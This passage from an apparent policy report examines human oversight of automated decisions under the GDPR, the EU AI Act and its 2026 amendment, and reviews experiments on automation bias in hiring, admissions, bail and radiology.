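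National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change more than the second. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that seemed to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and moves the point about contracts into the preamble. The June draft of the Council's negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps that point in the preamble and adds that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

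Governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it that day in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, explains that negotiations between the Council and Parliament can start only then. The final wording could still change.

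Both the Commission's text and the June draft keep the word "solely", so the threshold problem would remain after the reform. But employers might have less reason to pay for a token reviewer if they could openly rely on the contract exception. They would then have to offer rejected applicants a human review, which might be no better than the token one.

### A recruiter with 20 seconds

Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applications. The software scores each applicant and proposes rejections, and a recruiter sees the score and a short summary before each rejection goes out. The recruiter spends 20 seconds on each rejection and can reverse it, but never does.

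At that speed the recruiter handles 180 rejections an hour, or 6,300 in a 35-hour week. If one rejection in 100 were wrong, a recruiter who caught every mistake would reverse 63 a week. A week with no reversals means the software is almost perfect or the recruiter is missing its mistakes. The employer could find out which by adding test applications to the queue, as the benefits agency did.

Under the EU guidelines, this decision is very likely solely automated because the recruiter, despite having authority, does not actually influence the results or consider all the relevant data. A court that followed the Amsterdam approach would ask the employer to show what the recruiter knew and checked, and a log full of 20-second approvals would be poor evidence.

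The SCHUFA ruling leads to a similar answer by different reasoning, because every low score ends in a rejection. An outside company that calculates the scores may also be making decisions, depending on its role. SCHUFA ran its scoring as its own business, but many recruitment software companies process applicants' data on the employer's instructions. When they do, the duties under Article 22 would fall mainly on the employer.

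The recruiter probably fails the UK test as well. Approving whatever appears on the screen is hardly active or genuine involvement, and the heavy reliance on profiling weakens the employer's case. In California, failing one requirement is enough to fail the test, and the recruiter fails the second because 20 seconds with a summary is not a review of the output and the other relevant information.

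The tests come apart when the recruiter works harder. The table gives the likely results for this recruiter and for two others.

| Recruiter | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a summary for 20 seconds, can reverse, never does | Solely automated | Solely automated | No human involvement |
| Understands the tool, reads every application in full, can reverse, never does | Uncertain. The review looks real, but the outcome still follows the score every time. | Probably meaningful, although the reliance on profiling counts against it | Human involvement |
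| Understands the tool and reads every application in full, but cannot reverse a rejection | Solely automated, unless someone with authority also reviews the case | Solely automated, with the same proviso | No human involvement, with the same proviso |

All three jurisdictions therefore require the reviewer to have real authority, but in none is it sufficient. They differ most over the second recruiter. California's rules concern what the reviewer knows, does and is allowed to do, so a low reversal rate is at most a reason for suspicion. An employer with poor software could pass if its recruiters study every application but miss the same mistakes as the software. Under SCHUFA, the link between score and outcome is central, so an employer with excellent software could be subject to Article 22 because its careful recruiters agree with it.

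A rejected applicant's position also depends heavily on where they applied. In the EU, the rejection is unlawful unless an exception applies. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to draw up a shortlist, but an employer with a few hundred would struggle to argue this. In the UK, the rejection may be lawful, but the applicant can contest it and ask for a person to intervene. In California, once the rules apply, the employer must notify applicants before it uses the software. It can refuse to let them opt out if it uses the software only to assess how well they would do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

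## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Under the AI Act, software that scores job applicants is a high-risk system whether or not a person reviews the scores. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Under the GDPR, by contrast, an employer can change its legal position by having a more careful recruiter review the software's output. The AI Act does exempt some tools that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never tools that profile people.

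The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, among other duties. Article 14 covers what providers must build into these systems, and Article 26 covers how deployers must use them and who must supervise them.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A hiring tool that sent rejections overnight, with no screen where anyone could see or stop them, would not meet this requirement, even if it ranked candidates well.

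Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act does not present oversight as a way to protect human autonomy, although earlier EU ethics guidelines did. Article 14 therefore does little to help an applicant who simply wants a person to decide.

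Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a stop button, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read every borderline application, or do both. This lets a provider leave much of the work to its customers.

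Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

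Most of this list concerns the overseer's knowledge and power. Fatigue and motives are missing, and these depend mainly on the deployer.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by matching faces against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and says that automatically recording both checks in the system's logs could be enough. The requirement to verify separately matters because Uber's two reviewers also had to agree, and that did not satisfy the Amsterdam court.

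Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person rule only if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of systems covered by the rule, so national legislators could remove the second check where a false match may lead to an arrest.

### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

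Article 26 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator.

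Article 26 does not mention time or caseload, and it lets deployers organise their own staff and resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. An employer could argue that allowing 20 seconds per rejection is part of how it organises its work. A regulator's best answer would probably be that a recruiter with 20 seconds lacks the necessary support. Corrêa and colleagues list the lack of rules on the duration of oversight and on organisation-level oversight among the Act's gaps.

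The Act allows fines for breaking either article of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### One hiring tool from provider to deployer

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. For example, a Canadian software company that sells a supermarket chain in Spain a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider under the Act.

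In testing, the company finds that the tool ranks people with career breaks too low. It reduces the problem but can't remove it, so it relies on human oversight to address the rest. The company adds a screen that shows the full application beside the score and marks any application with a career break. Recruiters can change a ranking or pause the tool. In the instructions, the company tells customers to have a trained recruiter read every marked application before rejecting it. The chain then has to find those recruiters, train them and let them overrule the tool.

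| Who | What they must do | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Identify the risks to applicants and choose measures to reduce them | Risk-management records |
| Software company | Build the screen, the override and the pause function | Technical documentation, which must assess the oversight measures needed |
| Software company | Explain the tool's accuracy, its limits and the oversight measures | Instructions for use |
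| Software company | Check the tool against the Act before selling it | EU declaration of conformity and CE marking |
| Supermarket chain | Assign competent, trained recruiters with authority and support | The Act names no document. Training records and a written power to override would help. |
| Supermarket chain | Follow the instructions and monitor the tool | Logs under the chain's control, which it must keep for at least six months |
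| Supermarket chain | Tell workers and applicants about the tool where the Act requires it | Copies of the notices |

Providers of hiring tools have to produce most of the paperwork, but nobody independent has to check it. They assess their own compliance, so the declaration of conformity shows only that the provider accepts responsibility for its claims.

The evidence about the recruiters is more limited. The logs may record that someone approved a rejection but not whether that person opened the application. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must describe their oversight arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a private company hiring its own staff usually does not have to write one.

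The chain could also become a provider itself and take on the software company's duties in the table. According to Data Protection Report, this happens if an organisation creates an AI agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs, or puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system. Once the high-risk duties for hiring tools start in December 2027, the original provider will have to help the new one by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and by giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so an employer that did so anyway would have to find the system's weaknesses without that help.

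### No required rate of caught errors

Suppose the tool wrongly recommends rejecting 40 good applicants in a month, and the chain's recruiters overrule 10 of those recommendations. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the tool, but neither it nor Article 26 sets a share of errors that overseers must catch. Every document in the table could be in order even if the recruiters had overruled none. The Act thus requires many of the conditions for meaningful oversight but does not require anyone to show that the oversight reduces harm.

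The Act sets no minimum for the share of a tool's errors that people must catch. A rate that suited a hiring tool would hardly suit a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy for the AI systems themselves. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions, so customers can at least compare it with a competitor's. Providers have no matching duty to state how many of the tool's errors people catch when they use it. Such a duty would not require a single minimum rate for every sector.

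A regulator might try to get this figure through Article 9, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A provider could test recruiters and software together, but the Act doesn't expressly require that, so it could also test the software alone.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) explains why the usual compliance tests work poorly for human oversight. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but may pass oversight that does not work. An experiment with real overseers is much more informative, but it is expensive, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and a software update can make them outdated.

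### The unfinished standard and guidelines

Providers can meet the Act's requirements in their own way, but following a *harmonised standard* makes this easier. This is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that any system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

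The draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. DIN, the German standards body, published the English version on 7 August as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October.

The draft is much more detailed than Article 14. It starts with risk scenarios and the time an overseer has to react, and also covers overload and cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. It then groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover when a provider may leave measures to the deployer and how much risk may then remain. For remote biometric identification, the draft includes ways to keep reviewers independent of each other or of the system, and technical means to block matches that nobody has reviewed.

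The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, separate from its clause on awareness of that bias. The testing clause comes closer than anything in Article 14 to checking whether overseers resist bad recommendations. How much difference it makes will depend on the pass criteria in the final version.

Nobody can yet rely on the draft for a presumption of compliance. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives practical recommendations until the standards are ready.

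The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft the Commission published in May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on how to comply was to follow. The draft was more than three months late and was open for comment until 23 June. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports no clear date for a final version.

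Advice on Articles 14 and 26 belongs in other guidelines, on the high-risk requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers. The Commission planned to develop these during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

These delays were the main reason the European Union gave for amending the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards were ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates.

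The amendment left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but changed several rules around them.

| Subject | Change | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff | Providers and deployers must support its development, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level | Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary training under Article 26 |
| Technical documentation | Smaller companies may use a simplified form | They can describe their oversight measures more briefly |
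| Overlap with product safety law | The Commission may limit certain duties where product law gives equivalent protection | Article 14 is among these duties, and Article 26 is not |
| Machinery | The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly | The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Guidelines | The Commission's task now includes Article 26 | Deployers should get official advice on assigning overseers |

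The amendment also clarified a grace period that could matter more than the new dates. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If the Canadian company sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can still sell that model in 2029 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. Companies update this kind of software often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A benefits agency could therefore use an older, non-compliant system for more than two and a half years after the rules start for new ones.

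### The dispute over testing

Ben Green argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that policies require of them, and that such policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable. On this view, Article 14 could do harm, because a company or agency could point to its overseer to justify using software it should have rejected.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act's requirement that providers help overseers remain aware of automation bias. They argue that awareness is hard to enforce and may not change what people do. A provider might add a warning to the screen and claim to have complied. The bias also comes from the system's design and from working conditions, which a duty of awareness does not change. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly, and want harmonised standards to refer to current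 research on how people work with AI.

Corrêa and colleagues share several of these doubts, and add that explanations of an AI system's output can encourage over-reliance. They still say human oversight seems better than no safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. This defence is fair if oversight adds to other protections, but weaker if a company uses the overseer to justify a system it would otherwise have had to improve.

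While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine urged lawmakers to acknowledge that human oversight cannot always work and to make randomised controlled trials part of the assessment of high-risk systems. It argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if a trial showed biases that overseers could not prevent. The final Act does not require such trials.

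In a trial of the hiring tool, recruiters might judge applications whose merits a panel had already agreed on. They would be randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. If those using the tool rejected more good applicants, or kept following its bad recommendations, the provider would have to change the design and test again.

A trial before sale would test the interface but not the supermarket's caseload, because the provider doesn't control how many applications each recruiter gets. Recruiters who know they are in a trial may also be more careful than usual. And since providers of hiring tools assess themselves, the company would judge its own trial unless the law required an outside examiner. A more workable rule might require providers to test whether people can catch errors with the interface, and deployers to add test cases to the normal workload to check whether their own staff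 catch them. This would take some staff time, but it would cover the working conditions that a provider's trial leaves out.

### The dispute over the delay

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly just gave more time. A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. Standards that apply across healthcare, policing and education may fit none of them well, and too few outside bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. Raposo adds that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers and money to cope with it.

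Only some of this applies to oversight of a hiring tool. A shortage of outside assessors does not hold back the tool's provider, who does not need one. The point about general standards is stronger, since DIN describes the draft standard on oversight as not specific to any sector. The time a person has to react to a factory robot differs greatly from the time a recruiter needs to read an application.

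In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli disputes how much the missing standards matter. Standards are voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, so the Act could legally apply without them. But it does need national authorities to enforce it, and Caroli considers the member states' delay in setting these up the bigger problem. This weakens the case for waiting for the standards, though a small company with no compliance team would find the Act harder to follow without the standards.

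AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* opposes the amendment altogether, arguing that lawmakers weakened safeguards before they began to apply. It says the Commission should have supported the original law with guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely work on standards. Although Raposo wants lighter duties and AlgorithmWatch wants to keep the strict ones, both criticise the Commission for changing the timetable while the practical tools were still missing.

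The fixed dates remove uncertainty about when the duties start, but they create a risk that the duties will start before supporting measures are ready, because the start no longer depends on them. The amendment's preamble calls on the Commission to have the measures ready in time. If the oversight standard is still a draft on 2 December 2027, the provider of a new hiring tool will have to work out for itself how to show that people can oversee the tool effectively.

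## How well people catch AI errors

The AI Act doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. Overseers also need to recognize when the system is right. A recruiter who overrules a hiring tool too readily will reject good recommendations along with bad ones, and may cause more mistakes than the tool would have made alone.

### When oversight reduces errors

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real system. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The overseer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but also overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs and so makes them wrong. The final error rate is then:

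*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors the overseer missed, and the second is the errors the overseer introduced. Oversight helps only if the overseer removes more errors than they add, which means *d*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 decisions.

| System's error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*d*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | Errors before oversight | Errors after oversight | Override rate |
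|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 500 | 390 | 4.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 500 | 580 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 4.1% | 500 | about 790 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 100 | 238 | 2.6% |

In the first row, the overseer removes 300 errors and adds 190. The second overseer is just as good at spotting errors but wrongly overrides 4% of correct outputs, twice as many as the first, and total errors rise to 580. Because correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1, an overseer reduces total errors only if *d* is more than 19 times *f*.

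The third overseer overrides the same share of outputs as the first but leaves about twice as many errors. Override rates alone, like those from Poland and Spain, therefore don't show whether an overseer is good or harmful.

The last row has the same overseer as the first but a better system. The required ratio is now 99, and the overseer more than doubles the number of errors. Someone who catches 60% of this system's errors reduces the total only if they override fewer than about 0.6% of its correct outputs.

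The model gives every mistake equal weight, although some mistakes often do more harm than others. If missing a brain bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and the tool's errors are all missed bleeds, the required ratio at a 5% error rate falls from 19 to 1.9. A cautious radiologist could then reduce harm while increasing the total number of mistakes. The model also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, although people who rarely see a system fail may stop looking for failures.

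### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias lowers *d*, because the overseer accepts errors they could have caught. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms it can take, in a review of earlier research. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. One way to measure errors of commission, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), is to count the cases in which someone changed a correct answer to match a wrong output. This leaves out people who would have got the case wrong anyway.

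*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is better than one's own judgment, and it raises *f*. In early experiments, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still outperformed the human alternative.

The same person can both accept errors that look plausible and reject correct outputs that look odd. Reducing one problem does not automatically reduce the other.

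### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. As a stand-in for work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan in a game and chose how much to repay.

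The researchers used these results to train AI models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out.

That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. They earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Those with an AI saw its grades of each applicant, and the researchers told them whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

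The professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more with an AI than without one, though most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these overseers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

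But the discriminatory, generic AI still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. An AI that favours the same group in every pair can change the overall result even if most people usually ignore it. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

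The experiment has several limits. Adding up numbers is unlike most jobs, and 12 choices are too few to show how people behave after months with a tool. The researchers trained the models on only 528 people and did not test them on a separate group, so they may have overstated the models' accuracy. The fieldwork dates from 2023, and the AI produced grades from a handful of facts. Professionals might respond differently to a current system that reads a whole application and writes a persuasive assessment.

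A US experiment on hiring found people far more willing to follow biased advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, obtained usable data from 528 people recruited from an online panel. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so every valid choice of three favoured one racial group over the other.

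The final analysis covered 1,526 rounds across 16 occupations. For high-status jobs, participants favoured white applicants about 49% of the time when they had no AI or a neutral one. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only white applicants, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched them. The recommendations often swayed even people who called them poor.

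In this experiment, participants could follow the AI without ever picking a visibly worse candidate. Each choice was defensible on its own, and the discrimination was visible only across many choices, so this is close to a worst case for an overseer who sees one case at a time. Most participants were also not experienced recruiters, and their choices did not affect real hiring.

The Joint Research Centre paid people for choosing well, warned them about the generic AI and asked for their own preferences first. The US researchers told participants only that the study compared AI recommendations with people's choices and looked at efficiency. Any of these differences could explain why one group followed the AI so much more closely, and neither experiment was designed to separate their effects.

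### Experts making real decisions

People whose decisions have real consequences seem to follow AI less closely than the online participants did. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment at a highly selective US university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well, and turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applications. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

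If the officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants with the luckier draw would have been admitted much more often. Their admission rate was only 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The estimate is also compatible with an effect of about one percentage point, which would be a substantial advantage because only about 4% of applicants with differing scores were admitted. The experiment therefore rules out heavy reliance on the exact score, but not a modest influence.

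The officers could also read recommendation letters, which the models did not use, and they had to balance several goals when choosing a class. Since nobody can say who should have been admitted, the experiment gives no values for *d* or *f*. It also compared one score with another, and the officers might have decided differently with no score.

In a similar trial in Wisconsin, researchers could compare judges' decisions with what happened next. They randomly varied whether a judge at a bail hearing saw the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that a formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature.

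Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the results of this trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen the recommendation. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

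Judges overrode the tool in 30% of cases. A later analysis found that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it. The overrides were therefore often reasonable, and not necessarily a sign that the judges were averse to algorithms.

Other research suggests some overseers are much better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a minority did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make good use of details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial.

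Child welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the score on their screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The model requires this kind of selective overriding. But discretion can also do harm. After Kentucky introduced recommended bail decisions based on risk scores, judges overrode them to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Lee and colleagues cite both findings.

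### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can measure errors directly when each case has a right answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of a similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

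In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These shares include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets' military and AI training may explain this, but the experiment cannot prove it. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people were more used to AI. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public. Since there were only two possible answers, many members of the public were close to guessing, which made it reasonable for them to take advice. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, but perhaps not fully.

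Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias. But the 45% probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, because the number of trials the researchers counted is almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce.

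Radiologists have much more expertise, but wrong advice can still mislead them badly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. What appeared to be an AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

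The results also allow a rough comparison with the AI alone. The radiologists' accuracy when the AI was wrong is *d*, and their error rate when it was right is *f*. The last column of the table shows the model's results using these values and the AI's 30% error rate in the second set.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied error rate (AI alone: 30%) |
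|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

On these figures, only the very experienced group would have improved on the AI, and only slightly. If the AI had been wrong in fewer than about 28% of cases, even they would have added more errors than they removed. This calculation counts every wrong rating equally, although confusing two neighbouring ratings may matter little to a patient. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the results do not carry over directly to a real clinical tool.

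A smaller experiment used a commercial AI tool and tracked where radiologists looked. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 10 radiologists read the same cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For cancers the AI had missed, the share a typical radiologist caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The radiologists also looked at these images slightly less closely when using AI. These misses are errors of omission, and the AI alone would have caught none of these cancers.

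False alarms had the opposite effect. Among healthy scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, the share that readers cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The AI put a percentage beside each mark, and a low one may have reassured readers about an area they would otherwise have found suspicious. The researchers suggest that developers focus more on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss some false alarms themselves.

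Less experienced readers of medical scans may find AI errors harder to catch. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without its help. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the AI.

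### Why the results conflict

One likely reason is how easily people can check the advice. Participants in the hiring experiment, where applicants were equally qualified, had nothing to check it against, whereas admissions officers had a whole file. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) notes that medical professionals are especially likely to follow incorrect suggestions when they have little information for questioning them. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on whether time pressure makes this worse as inconsistent.

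Judges and admissions officers also have more at stake, because they answer for real decisions, while people in an online experiment lose at most a small payment. This probably makes experts more careful but may also make them defensive. Fear of repercussions seems to have been one reason Polish job-centre staff almost never changed a profile.

Experience helps in most of the medical experiments, though not always enough. The kind of experience may also matter. A radiologist with 20 years of practice can recognise a tumour, but may not know which tumours a new AI tool tends to miss.

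Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that ordinary people predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm in an experiment that gave them immediate feedback on whether they were right, and did considerably worse in experiments without it. Real overseers often get their feedback late or never. For example, an employer does not usually find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

How errors are spread across cases also affects how many of them people catch. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them reason to trust the AI, and then errors in 30% of cases. Someone who oversees a good commercial tool might go days without seeing an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Experiments with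 many errors may therefore overstate how well people would catch rare ones.

People's behaviour also changes as they use a system, and most trials are not designed to detect this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took repeated use into account. Over time, users might trust a system too much, start ignoring its alerts, or learn when it is reliable. Judges in Virginia used sentencing risk scores less over the years, so automation bias does not always grow with use.

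Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and withdrawing the AI at different times for different people. Researchers could then compare new users with experienced ones and see whether people who lose the AI do worse than people who never had it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's advice, as the benefits agency does, reduced over-reliance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of medical images gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

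If those figures held elsewhere, the AI would help readers overall as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. But this compares readers with and without AI, so it does not show whether readers with AI would do better than the AI alone. The figures also do not show how much the delay helped, because they do not include readers who saw the AI's answer from the start.

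Explanations can encourage over-reliance, but according to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that points a benefits reviewer to an outdated income record is useful because the reviewer can look at the date. A list of factors and weights gives the reviewer much less to check.

Making corrections easy also helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. This supports the benefits agency's rule that approvals and overrides both need a short reason.

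Confidence scores can influence people without making them more accurate. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not have helped them because the advice was right or wrong at random under either description. A confidence score is useful only if the system is right more often when the score is high.

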